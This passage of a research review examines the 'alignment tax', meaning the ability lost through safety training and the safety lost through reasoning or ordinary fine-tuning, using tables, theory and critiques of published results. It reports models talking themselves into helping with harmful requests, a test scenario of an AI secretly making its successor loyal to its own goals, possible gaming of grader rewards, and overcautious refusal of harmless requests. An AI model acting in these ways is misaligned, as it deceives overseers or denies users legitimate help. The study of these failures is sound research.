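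Other scores fell. The 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 86.6% to 83.2% on MATH-500, despite the paper's statement that SafeChain preserved performance on every test. These results are good evidence that the harm to reasoning from safety training can be small, but poor evidence that such training improves it.

Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, tested whether safety training has to come last. They remade s1.1-7B, a smaller relative of Huang and colleagues' model, by training on safety examples and the 1,000 reasoning examples together. With as few as 50 safety examples, the model refused more than 95% of harmful requests and did no worse on GPQA and MATH-500. This is strong evidence that the trade-off is avoidable, at least for this model, although Yong and Bach changed both the number of safety examples and the order of training.

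### Replications on other models

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) also found the loss using a similar procedure in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. One of them had led the original study. They trained s1.1-7B on each of three safety datasets, again with five passes and the same learning rate, and averaged the scores on GPQA, MATH500 (school mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge).

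| Version | Reasoning average | Harmful answers on BeaverTails |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, before reasoning training | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| s1.1-7B, after reasoning training | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| s1.1-7B with DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| s1.1-7B with STAR-1 | 40.7% | 17.1% |
| s1.1-7B with R1-ACT | 21.1% | 40.0% |

STAR-1 and R1-ACT both contain written-out reasoning about whether a request is harmful. R1-ACT damaged reasoning far more than STAR-1 did and reduced harmful answers less, so the loss in reasoning was not proportional to the gain in safety. On three other safety tests, the two datasets did equally well on average. Reasoning training followed by STAR-1 returned the model's average scores almost exactly to where they began.

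However, the averages are a rough guide. On MMLU-Pro, reasoning training cut the score from 57.4% to 28.7%, which is hard to explain as a loss of knowledge. The model may often have run out of tokens, because the test allowed only 5,000 for thinking and answer together.

The source of the safety examples made a large difference. When Xie and colleagues had s1.1-7B reword DirectRefusal before training on it, the model's reasoning average was 48.7% instead of 18.5%, and it remained nearly as safe. *ThinkSafe* (2026) similarly found that safety examples written by a different family of models consistently lowered reasoning. The refusals in these experiments train much the same safety behavior whichever model writes them, so much of the loss in reasoning seems to come from training on text unlike the model's own.

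Another experiment suggests even more clearly that the damage to reasoning doesn't depend on whether safety training works. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) trained three small models, including Qwen3-8B, on refusals written by another model. All three got worse at school mathematics and became easier to talk into harmful answers. When the researchers used only simple refusals, two of the models became safer than they had been originally, but the loss in mathematics was about the same.

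Reinforcement learning, which Huang and colleagues left for future work, appears to do less harm. Sun and colleagues trained reasoning models with a standard reinforcement learning method called GRPO, using a single reward for safe answers, and averaged the models' scores on five tests of mathematics, programming and knowledge. The 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 65.5 to 61.8. The 14-billion-parameter model's average fell only from 73.4 to 72.5, while its rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT rose from 76.7% to 95.0%. Fine-tuning on STAR-1 lowered the same two models' averages by 4.0 and 4.7 points, so reinforcement learning had a clear advantage only in the larger model.

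Sun and colleagues also applied their own method, which trains on reasoning problems alongside the safety data, to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and is far larger than any other model here. Its MMLU score fell only slightly, from 86.6 to 85.3, but MMLU mostly tests knowledge, and a model could lose some ability to solve long problems without losing many points on it.

### Reasoning training weakens earlier safety training

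The largest change in safety in Huang and colleagues' first experiment came before they did any safety training. Turning Qwen-32B-instruct into a reasoning model more than tripled its harmful score, although the 1,000 training examples were science problems and puzzles. The other two reasoning models also had higher harmful scores than Qwen-32B-instruct. (Huang and colleagues treat Qwen-32B-instruct as the starting point for all three, but Jiang and colleagues list the plain Qwen2.5-32B for the DeepSeek model, so that comparison may not be a true before and after.)

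Yong and Bach found the same effect in models from several families, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. They gave each model the 313 harmful requests in StrongREJECT and had another model rate the answers. The models gave harmful answers less than 5% of the time before reasoning training and 60% to 95% of the time afterwards.

The models could still recognize harmful requests. When Yong and Bach asked them to classify the same requests, they labelled 95–99% as unsafe. But during their long thinking, they often came up with an innocent reason for the request, such as the user being a security professional, and then helped. This happened in 20–60% of the harmful cases, so it explains only part of the effect. One of Jiang and colleagues' experiments also suggests that thinking contributes to unsafe responses. When they forced R1-7B to answer without thinking, its rate of safe responses on StrongREJECT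 rose from 36.4% to 99.7%, with no new training.

The size of the effect depends on how developers train for reasoning. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after two kinds of reasoning training. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 9.9% of 1,000 BeaverTails requests. The rate rose to 50.3% after supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions, which produced s1.1-32B, and to 15.7% after reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with checkable answers. Across all the models and tests in the paper, supervised fine-tuning raised the rate by about 25 percentage points, and reinforcement learning lowered it by 3.

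Cho and colleagues concluded that this kind of reinforcement learning avoids the trade-off, which is slightly too strong. Their average includes two models made from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which already gave harmful answers to 62.6% of the BeaverTails requests and so had little safety to lose. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct was much safer at the start, and its rate of harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, more than chance would explain. Yong and Bach also saw large losses of safety in some models trained only by reinforcement learning. Cho and colleagues stopped training early, which may be why their models changed less.

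*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with matching assistants on a wider range of behaviour. The reasoning models averaged 70.8% on MATH500, compared with 49.8% for the assistants. In models trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model, a safety score based on resistance to adversarial requests fell from 80% to 20%.

Supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning preserved the assistants' behaviour least. The fine-tuned models' toxicity score under neutral instructions rose from 17.7% to 41.9%, compared with 31.4% for reinforcement learning. They also became overcautious in places, refusing 82.7% of ordinary questions about right and wrong that the original assistants almost always answered. Reinforcement learning, however, did worst on stereotyping.

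The most recent results show a smaller effect. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* used Qwen3 models, whose long thinking can be turned on or off. Turning it on raised the rate of unsafe answers from 31.7% to 40.8% in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, but only from 18.3% to 20.0% in the 8-billion-parameter one. Because both modes use the same weights, this comparison measures the effect of thinking before an answer, but not any damage from the training that taught the model to think.

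Reasoning models are not always less safe than ordinary ones. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026) tested 32 open models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest were all reasoning models (two versions of OpenAI's GPT-OSS and one of Alibaba's Qwen3-Next). This shows that a model can be both safe and able to reason, but not that reasoning made these models safer, because models from different developers differ in too many other ways. The large safety losses in other experiments mostly occurred when researchers trained an existing assistant to reason and included nothing to maintain its safety.

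## Theory: why training for safety could cost ability

Safety training could make a model less capable for two main reasons. One is the forgetting seen in the earlier experiments, a side effect of how developers train that better training could avoid. The other is overlap, in which safety and ability depend partly on the same internal features, so changing one also changes the other. Overlap is harder to avoid because it could affect any method that changes the shared features.

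Ordinary fine-tuning can also make a model forget. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 ordinary instructions and answers from Alpaca, a public dataset, and its score on MMLU fell from 68.6% to 55.0%. With 5,000 examples it fell to 28.0%, little better than guessing. Training the same model on about 10,000 refusals of harmful requests lowered the score only to 63.1%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the ordinary training used a learning rate two and a half times as high, but it shows that a model can lose a lot of ability without becoming any safer. The loss also depended on the training method. With LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, the 5,000 ordinary examples lowered the score by only about three points.

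*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) provides the main evidence for overlap. The researchers looked for a part of the weights that affects only safety. In five open models, they found the directions in which alignment training had changed the weights most. They then fine-tuned the aligned models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. This made both the mathematics training and the harmful training more effective than keeping the part along random directions. When the researchers mixed harmful examples into the mathematics data and removed the part of the change along the alignment directions, the models became both less harmful and worse at mathematics.

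This is good evidence that safety is not stored in a separate part of the weights. It is weaker evidence that safety training reduces ability, because the directions may be the ones where any change has a large effect, and a change along a shared direction could improve ability as easily as reduce it.

### Young's geometry of the tax

*What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) gives a mathematical version of the overlap explanation, starting from the linear representation hypothesis. Each layer of a model represents the text it is processing as a list of d numbers, where d is the model's width. We can picture this list as a point in a space with d dimensions. According to the hypothesis, concepts correspond to directions in this space, so moving the point in a particular direction might make the model more likely to refuse.

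Young picks one layer and defines two directions in it, each an arrow of length 1. Safety increases along the safety direction, v. The capability direction, c, is the one along which the model's score on some task rises fastest. Training shifts the point by an arrow δ, and the resulting safety gain S and change in ability A are the parts of δ that lie along v and c:

S = v · δ

A = c · δ

Because of the KL penalty, δ can't be longer than some budget B.

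Let α be the angle between v and c. The best shifts lie in the same plane as v and c and use the whole budget. If such a shift makes an angle φ with c, then A = B cos φ and S = B cos(α − φ). Eliminating φ gives the trade-off frontier, which is the largest safety gain available for each change in ability:

S = A cos α + sin α · √(B² − A²)

Suppose B is 1 and α is 120°, so that safety and ability pull partly against each other. Shifting the model straight along v gives the full safety gain of 1 and changes ability by cos 120°, a loss of 0.5. A developer who refuses to lose any ability can still get a safety gain of sin 120°, or 0.866. Most of the safety is therefore free, and only the last 13% costs anything. Accepting a loss of 0.25 already brings the gain to 0.96. (These numbers are fractions of the largest change the budget allows, not points on a test.)

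Young defines the tax rate, τ, as the squared length of v's projection onto the space of capability directions. With a single ability this is cos² α, which is 0.25 in the example. The largest safety gain that leaves ability unchanged is

B · √(1 − τ)

which again comes to 0.866.

If α is 60° instead, the tax rate is still 0.25 and the free safety gain is still 0.866, but the full safety gain of 1 now raises ability by 0.5. The same tax rate can accompany a loss or a gain in ability, because squaring removes the sign. So τ measures how strongly safety and ability are coupled, not how much ability the model loses.

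Young's comment that when τ is 1 "any safety gain requires capability loss" is therefore wrong if v and c coincide. Then α is 0, the frontier becomes S = A, and every gain in safety brings an equal gain in ability. With one ability, the comment is right only if v and c point in opposite directions. Young does derive a "negative tax" elsewhere in the paper, but still describes small angles as the hard case. Young also hopes developers could measure the tax rate for each ability before training and predict which abilities will decline, but that prediction requires v · c itself, including its sign.

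Ability rises by 0.5 in the 60° example. That is a bonus compared with no training, but using the whole budget on ability would have raised it by 1.

### Whether the tax shrinks as models grow

Language models seem to represent many more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to each other. Some unrelated concepts will overlap slightly just because the space is crowded. Young therefore splits the tax rate into two parts:

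τ ≈ τ₀ + m′/d

The fixed part, τ₀, comes from abilities that are related to safety. Young's example is persuasive writing, which may use the same understanding of a reader as manipulation does. The other part comes from m′ abilities that are unrelated to safety. Two random directions in d dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/d, so these abilities add about m′/d. With 40 such abilities, this part is 0.02 at a width of 2,000 and 0.005 at a width of 8,000. If the number of abilities grows in proportion to the width, this part doesn't shrink.

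This effect looks too small to explain why Anthropic's larger models lost less ability than its small ones. At a width of 2,000, achieving the full safety gain would typically change an unrelated ability by about 2% as much as using the same budget to improve that ability directly, and would be as likely to raise it as lower it.

Young proposes testing the scaling result by plotting the tax on each task against width within one family of models. If the tax keeps falling, the overlap was due to crowding, but if it levels off, safety and the task are really related. The test should also measure the directions themselves, since larger models may forget less, which would produce a similar plot.

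Nobody seems to have done this. Young reports no experiments, and Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, found no paper that directly measures how the burden of alignment changes with model size. The closest work on the tax was Anthropic's early experiments, which compared test scores, not directions. Canale's pilot used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and counted the training examples needed to correct faults such as false answers. A correction counted only if the model's MMLU score stayed within two points of its starting value, so the pilot limited the loss of ability instead of measuring it. Still, the smallest model lost ability as training corrected it, and it met the target in only one of six runs on false answers and risky dispositions, which hints that small models lose more ability than large ones.

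The assumption about crowding has better support. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, showed in a toy model that the squared overlaps between crowded features shrink in inverse proportion to width. Four families of open language models matched the toy model's predictions. But the paper studied features in general and didn't examine whether safety overlaps with any particular ability.

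### How realistic the assumptions are

Young's analysis covers one layer at a time, while training changes all of them. The calculation is easy to repeat for every layer, but the theory has no rule for combining the results into a prediction about the model's answers.

A more serious problem is that Young uses one average shift for all inputs. Safety training is supposed to change how a model answers harmful requests without changing its answers to mathematics problems. If the model shifts towards refusal only when a request is harmful, its mathematics score needn't change, whatever the angle between v and c. Young acknowledges that the average is unsuitable for studying deliberate attacks, but it also seems doubtful for studying ordinary refusals.

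The theory fits steering better. Researchers steer a model by adding the same vector to its internal representations for every prompt, without retraining the model. But even for steering, Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2024) reached a different result in *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods*. In their theory, alignment at first rises in proportion to the vector's length, while helpfulness falls with the square of the length. Halving the vector therefore keeps half of the alignment gain with only a quarter of the helpfulness loss, so small corrections reduce helpfulness very little. Helpfulness declined as predicted when they measured it on question answering and programming.

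The two theories differ because Wolf and colleagues treat the added vector as random noise with respect to right and wrong answers, whereas Young assumes that ability rises steadily in a definite direction. Young's assumption is reasonable for a small change to a model that still has room to improve. If the model is already about as good at a task as it can be, no small change will help much, so the capability direction means little. Large changes are also a problem because, as Young points out, the directions may rotate.

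The idea of a single safety direction also looks too simple, even for refusal, which is only one part of safety. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that refusal occupies cones with up to five dimensions in all the models tested. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 kinds of refusal and finds a different direction for each, although the safety-related ones are fairly close together. Young's definitions allow for several safety directions, so these results don't refute the theory, but they make v harder to measure.

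Young shows that several earlier experiments fit the theory, but admits that they would fit many similar theories equally well. The theory states the overlap explanation precisely, but it is not evidence for that explanation until someone measures v and c in a real model and uses them to predict a loss.

### Why ordinary training erodes safety

Training for ability can also damage safety, as it did in many of the reasoning models. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, relate this damage to factors including how similar the training data are. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, explain it by the curvature of the training landscape.

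The theory concerns the model's weights, not its internal representations. Its premise is that safety depends on a few of the billions of directions in which the weights can change, and that even a small movement along these few does a lot of damage to safety. Training on something unrelated, such as mathematics, should start out almost at right angles to them. But training moves downhill on a curved surface, where height is the model's error on the new task, and the curvature can bend its path towards the sensitive directions.

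If this happens, the distance moved along the sensitive directions grows with the square of the training time t, as it does for an object accelerating from rest. The damage grows with the square of that distance. Early in training, it therefore grows at least in proportion to

λ · γ² · t⁴

where λ is the sharpness of the sensitive directions and γ is the strength of the bending. If the damage follows this law, doubling the training time multiplies it by 16, which could explain why safety sometimes seems to collapse suddenly. It would also mean that projection methods, which steer training away from sensitive directions, fail unless they keep updating those directions.

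The fourth power appears because the curvature theory assumes the model is already as safe as it can be, so a tiny movement in any direction does almost no harm. Young assumes safety can still improve. The two theories are compatible because the curvature theory describes losing a property and Young's describes gaining one. The curvature theory could also give a mathematical account of forgetting, in which safety training damages a skill the model has already mastered, even if safety and the skill share no direction.

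Springer and colleagues tested only part of the theory. They confirmed that a few directions carry most of the curvature. They also fine-tuned Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B on seven datasets and measured how far the weights had moved along the sensitive directions. This measurement mostly separated the datasets that did serious damage from the milder ones when they trained all the weights, but not when they used LoRA. They didn't measure the bending or check the fourth-power law, which together are the most distinctive part of the theory.

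The damage also varied widely. On a scale from 1 to 5, training on 100 school mathematics problems raised Qwen's harmfulness from 1.24 to 3.42, but Llama's only from 1.11 to 1.38. With LoRA, Llama's score fell slightly to 1.10, which contradicts the paper's statement that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful.

Guo and colleagues' measurements support the idea that safety is unusually concentrated. In the parts of the network they examined, the steepest directions accounted for 49% of the measured curvature for refusals, compared with 27% for science questions. This may be why ordinary training tends to damage safety more than ability. After training on the 100 Alpaca examples, the version of Llama trained on 10,000 refusals answered 60% of the harmful requests in one test, up from none. Its MMLU score fell from 63.1% to 47.2%, which is a smaller change but not a mild one, as Guo and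 colleagues describe it.

They also found that safety training made the landscape around refusals roughly a hundred times flatter in most layers, which doesn't fit well with the sharp curvature in Springer and colleagues' theory. Some flattening is expected, because they measured it on examples from the safety training set, where a trained model has few errors left to correct. The 100 ordinary examples then made the landscape steeper again, but only in the last layers.

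This damage was easy to repair. When the researchers copied the final layer's activity from the safe model into the damaged one, they restored 97% of its original preference for refusing. Retraining the damaged model on just ten safety examples brought its harmful answers back to zero. Evidently, the damaged model had kept most of what it needed to recognize a harmful request, but its last layers had stopped turning that recognition into a refusal.

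## Experiments that try to remove the loss

Researchers have tried to remove the loss of ability with methods aimed at four possible causes. Safety updates may disturb weights that other skills need, the training text may differ too much from the model's own, the model may be learning to copy fixed answers, or safety may come too late in training. If a method aimed at one cause restores ability without reducing safety, that is some evidence that the cause contributes to the loss. The evidence is weaker when a method changes several things at once, as most do.

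### Steering safety updates away from ability

If interference between updates is the problem, removing the part of each safety update that affects ability should help. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, did this using orthogonal gradient projection (OGPSA). They computed one gradient for each of two sets of ordinary examples, about 200 testing helpfulness and another 200 testing truthfulness. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights affects the model's error most. They then subtracted from every safety update the part that lay along these two directions.

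Suppose a model has only two weights. Ordinary safety training would change them by (5, 0), and the direction that matters for ability is u = (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The part of the update along u has length

5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3

Subtracting 3u = (1.8, 2.4) from the original update leaves (3.2, −2.4). The new update is at right angles to u, so a small step along it should leave ability almost unchanged. It makes 64% as much progress on safety as the original update, or 80% if we scale it to the original length. Young's formula also gives 80% for this angle.

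The researchers trained two assistants on 10,000 safety examples, using SFT followed by DPO. In this table, a higher StrongREJECT score means safer answers. IFEval tests whether a model follows precise instructions, and SimpleQA consists of short factual questions.

| Version | StrongREJECT | IFEval | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 44.8 | 64.3 | 73.5 | 3.3 |
| after ordinary safety training | 95.5 | 51.9 | 72.1 | 0.5 |
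| after safety training with OGPSA | 97.1 | 64.0 | 70.6 | 3.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 56.6 | 67.3 | 71.1 | 1.9 |
| after ordinary safety training | 99.9 | 43.3 | 69.0 | 0.3 |
| after safety training with OGPSA | 94.5 | 57.7 | 70.0 | 3.3 |

OGPSA prevented nearly all of Qwen's loss in following instructions and more than half of Llama's, which supports interference as a cause. But Qwen's MMLU score fell further with OGPSA than without it, and Llama's safety improved less. On WildChat, another safety test, ordinary training raised Llama's score from 15.8 to 59.4, while training with OGPSA raised it only to 45.8.

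The paper summarizes the results as an "average gain", which OGPSA raised from 19.7% to 33.0% for Llama. This figure is misleading because it averages the percentage changes on ten tests, which gives very large weight to a test with very low scores. The difference between 0.3 and 3.3 on SimpleQA is enough to account for the whole improvement. The IFEval scores are much better evidence.

OGPSA also takes longer than ordinary SFT (2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes), partly because it has to keep recomputing the ability directions. When the researchers computed them only once, the protection on SimpleQA disappeared. This fits Springer and colleagues' argument that projection fails unless the directions are kept up to date, although the SimpleQA scores are too low to prove much.

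Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, used a different kind of projection, called NSPO. They ran 1,000 samples of common-sense, mathematics and programming text through the model and recorded the numbers that reached each weight matrix. If K stands for these numbers, an update Δ to the matrix leaves its output on the sampled text unchanged when

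ΔK = 0

NSPO projects every update so that it has almost no effect on how the model processes ordinary text. Suppose a layer had two weights and ordinary text sent a signal only through the first. NSPO would freeze that weight and train the second, which harmful requests might still use. Young's theory assumes one average shift for all inputs, but NSPO relies on different inputs using the weights differently.

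Niu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on about 11,000 safety examples. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 41.9% to 19.5% on SORRY-Bench and from 13.8% to 0.5% on HarmBench, another set of harmful requests. Its scores on MMLU, mathematics and programming hardly changed. Llama3-8B-Instruct also became much safer, but its scores fell somewhat more on a few tests.

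Their comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is a fairly direct test of interference. Without a constraint, the training made the models safe but much less capable. Adding a KL penalty preserved ability but severely weakened safety. NSPO replaced the penalty with projection and kept most of the safety and ability, though a trade-off remained. When the researchers built K from 2,000 samples instead of 500, the models kept more ability but became less safe, because safety training had fewer directions left to use.

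Niu and colleagues also prove that NSPO preserves ability, but the proof covers only the sampled text. It requires ΔK to be exactly zero, but in practice they allowed updates along directions that the text used slightly.

### Training on the model's own text

Xie and colleagues blamed the loss on text unlike the model's own. They reword that text using a method they call distribution-grounded refinement, and keep the original wherever the new version rambles or comments on the task instead of doing it.

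They tested the explanation by varying the mixture of original and reworded safety examples. With 600 examples in total, reasoning accuracy rose from 29.0% to 66.4% as the share of reworded examples went from none to all. In another experiment, increasing the number of original examples from 100 to 600 lowered accuracy from 56.6% to 16.4%. Training on 600 original examples seems to have given 29.0% in one experiment and 16.4% in the other, which suggests that the exact figures aren't reliable. The trend is still large enough to be convincing for this model.

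In *ThinkSafe*, the model writes its own safety examples. The researchers put an instruction before each harmful request, saying that the request is harmful and that the model should refuse. They use a separate moderation model to discard unsafe answers, then remove the instruction and train the original model on the remaining answers, along with its normal answers to harmless requests.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) trained models on the models' own answers, written during training. The researchers made a teacher by steering a copy of the same model until it refused everything. They found the 50 tokens that steering most consistently made more likely, such as "illegal" and "unethical", and trained the model to match the teacher's probabilities for only those tokens. This took just 100 harmful requests.

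| Method | Model | Harmful answers, before and after | Average ability, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | s1.1-32B | 59.5% → 2.7% | 68.4 → 60.1 |
| ThinkSafe | Qwen3-8B | 35.1% → 9.1% | 76.1 → 78.4 |
| ThinkSafe | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 52.3% → 27.1% | 67.7 → 67.6 |
| SafeSteer | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| SafeSteer | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

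The three groups used different tests, so scores are only really comparable within a row. Refinement reduced the loss but didn't remove it. Training on the same safety examples in their original wording lowered s1.1-32B's average to 47.0, so rewording them prevented about 60% of the loss. SafeSteer barely changed Llama's safety, so its small effect on Llama's ability isn't very informative.

The best evidence about the cause comes from *ThinkSafe*, which swapped safety training data between models. Qwen3-1.7B lost only half a point on reasoning when it trained on safety examples it had written itself, but 22.6 points when it trained on examples from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, a model of similar size from another family. Both sets came from the same procedure, so the source of the text probably explains most of the difference.

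Training on unfamiliar text doesn't always reduce reasoning performance, though. Qwen3-8B's reasoning average rose with all five rival methods the ThinkSafe team tried, including training on the DirectRefusal dataset, which had halved the average in Huang and colleagues' experiment. One reason may be that the team used LoRA. Xie and colleagues trained all the weights in most of their experiments, but when they combined refinement with a form of LoRA, s1.1-7B became much safer and its average rose from 57.8 to 59.2.

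LoRA alone does not reliably remove the loss. The exchanged data still caused a loss with LoRA, and in Sun, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, SFT and DPO with LoRA lowered Llama's IFEval score to 16.8, compared with 43.3 after ordinary training.

Training on the model's own answers isn't always enough either, because how broadly the training changes the model also matters. When Li and colleagues matched the teacher on the whole vocabulary instead of 50 tokens, the models still learned from answers they had written themselves, but their average score on mathematics and programming was 0.4 to 3.9 points lower.

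### Rewarding good answers instead of copying them

Supervised fine-tuning pushes a model towards one particular answer, even if it could have refused just as safely in different words. Reinforcement learning allows any wording that earns a reward. But when Sun, Liu and colleagues used a single reward for safe answers, their 7-billion-parameter model's ability score still fell by 3.7 points.

Their full method, SAVeR², gives the model separate rewards for assessing the request's safety, avoiding harmful content, reaching an answer that matches its reasoning, and offering something useful. It also mixes reasoning problems into the training and projects the safety updates. Unlike OGPSA, it removes a safety update's overlap with the reasoning updates only when the two conflict, so it keeps any overlap that would improve both.

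SAVeR² raised the 7-billion-parameter model's rate of safe answers on StrongREJECT from 52.1% to 99.0%, while its average ability score fell from 65.5 to 64.8. In the 14-billion-parameter model, safety rose from 76.7% to 100% and ability from 73.4 to 73.8. The smaller model's programming ability fell more than its average, from 39.8% to 33.7% on LiveCodeBench.

It is hard to tell which part of the method is responsible for the result. Removing the reasoning problems lowered the smaller model's LiveCodeBench score by a further 3.6 points, and removing the projection lowered it by 1.2. The safety rewards come from GPT-4o's grades and can't be checked like the answer to a mathematics problem, so a model could learn to score well without becoming safer.

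The reverse question is whether safety survives training for ability. Cho and colleagues use a theorem to explain why reinforcement learning on checkable problems damaged it less than supervised fine-tuning did. Suppose a model can approach a prompt in several ways. Approach r has probability p₀(r) before training and leads to a correct answer with probability g(r). Training with a KL penalty of strength β ideally gives each approach a new probability proportional to

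p₀(r) · exp( g(r) / β )

When β is 0.1 and one approach succeeds ten percentage points more often than another, training multiplies its probability relative to the other by about 2.7. This shift reduces safety if the less safe approaches succeed more often, and leaves it unchanged if the successful approaches are as safe as the others.

The theorem treats each prompt separately, so it leaves out the main danger, which is that mathematics training changes weights the model also uses to respond to harmful requests, even though the training contains no such requests. The experiments are therefore better evidence than the theorem that this kind of training can largely preserve safety.

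### Adding safety before post-training

Yong and Bach largely avoided the loss by mixing safety examples into reasoning training instead of adding them afterwards. *Alignment Pretraining* started even earlier, during pretraining. It trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text. For one version, it added artificial documents that made up about 1% of the text, including news articles, stories and lecture transcripts, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and behaves well.

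They then gave the models thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make the successor follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own goals. The base model picked the misaligned action 45% of the time without the added documents and 9% of the time with them. On scenarios from sources that the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%, so the model hadn't simply memorized the answers.

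The effect persisted after post-training. For models prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the rates were 34% without the documents and 9% with them.

The documents did lower ability. After post-training, the ordinary model averaged 49% on seven tests, and the model trained on the documents throughout averaged 45%. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, the score fell from 85% to 74%. The researchers call this a minimal safety tax, which seems too generous for a loss of four points out of 49. Some of the loss may be chance, since they trained each version only once, with each run taking about 20,000 hours on an H100, a chip widely used for AI training.

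The timing results don't support the idea that earlier is better. When the researchers added the documents only in the last 1% of base-model training, the ability average was 47% instead of 45%. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model that had seen ten times as many documents throughout. Adding them late cost less ability and worked nearly as well. (Even the late version came before any training as an assistant, so this doesn't test safety training as a separate last stage.)

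Removing text reduced misaligned choices less than adding text did. When the researchers filtered out most discussion of AI, about 9% of the pretraining data, the rate of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 31%. The average ability score fell by about one point.

Developers can also filter dangerous knowledge out of the training data, so that the model has little to reveal even if it doesn't refuse. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes this as a safeguard for openly released models, which anyone can retrain. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tested it by removing medical knowledge. When individual tokens were filtered out, a model with 1.8 billion parameters would need about 7,000 times as much computing power to reach the same level in medicine as an unfiltered model.

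For the same reduction in medical ability, filtering individual tokens did less damage to other subjects than filtering whole documents. Token filtering became more effective as training compute increased, and the classifiers that chose the tokens used a small fraction of the pretraining compute. The filtering is meant to remove ability in one subject, so the alignment tax is the harmless knowledge lost along with it. A developer who filtered out dangerous virology would probably make the assistant less useful to doctors and vaccine researchers.

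### When other researchers run the methods

Most of these results come from the people who invented the method being tested, and the available comparisons often come from people who invented a rival method. Li and colleagues reran NSPO while testing SafeSteer and found almost no gain in safety on three of four models. The average rate of harmful answers went from 4.59% to 4.68% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and stayed at 3.75% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Only Qwen3-4B improved, from 2.87% to 1.18%.

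This doesn't show that NSPO fails, because the two groups judged answers differently and the starting models already looked much safer in Li and colleagues' tests. NSPO also left Llama's scores almost unchanged on every safety test, so the training in the rerun may have had little effect on the model. If so, the rerun is weak evidence about whether NSPO preserves ability, because a model that barely changes keeps its ability anyway.

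Results for another method, W-DOOR, disagree even more. After applying it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, Niu and colleagues measured 71.1% on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, while Li and colleagues measured 1.4%. A gap that large probably comes from differences in the training or testing set-up, so a single rerun by a competitor is weak evidence for or against a method.

ThinkSafe's reruns of older methods show that a method can also stop working on newer models. SafeChain had made earlier reasoning models safer, but it raised Qwen3-8B's harmful answers on StrongREJECT from 4.5% to 39.0%. Qwen3-8B was already fairly safe, and SafeChain trained it on examples from DeepSeek-R1, which may have been less safe.

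Many of the safety scores also reward refusal, which makes an overcautious model look good. With the version of SAVeR² that gave it a 99.0% safety score, the 7-billion-parameter model refused 48% of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, compared with 5% for the original model. Training on harmless examples reduced this to 22% but made the model slightly less safe. Xie and colleagues made s1.1-7B refuse nearly all harmful requests with only ten examples from STAR-1, but it answered just 30% of the harmless requests in a similar test. Mathematics and programming tests don't detect this kind of loss because their questions don't look dangerous.

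ThinkSafe did much better on this measure, with Qwen3-8B refusing only 1.2% of harmless requests. *Alignment Pretraining* avoids the problem by testing choices between actions, though a model that picks the right action in a short scenario may not do so during a long task.

Nearly all the models in these experiments have 32 billion parameters or fewer. The exception is the full DeepSeek-R1, which Sun, Liu and colleagues trained with SAVeR² on 1,024 chips. They didn't train a second copy with ordinary safety methods, so nobody knows how much ability it would have lost that way.

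## What benchmark scores miss: confidence and variety of answers

After alignment training, models often become overconfident in their wrong answers or start giving nearly the same reply every time someone asks an open question. Either change can leave a model's score the same on most tests of ability, because those tests count right answers.

### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. If it gives 100 answers with 90% confidence and 70 are right, its confidence is 20 points too high. If 60 of another 100 answers are right and it gave those with 60% confidence, its confidence in them matches its accuracy exactly.

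To turn such gaps into one number, the expected calibration error, researchers sort the answers into groups by confidence and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

Σ (n_g / N) · | accuracy_g − confidence_g |

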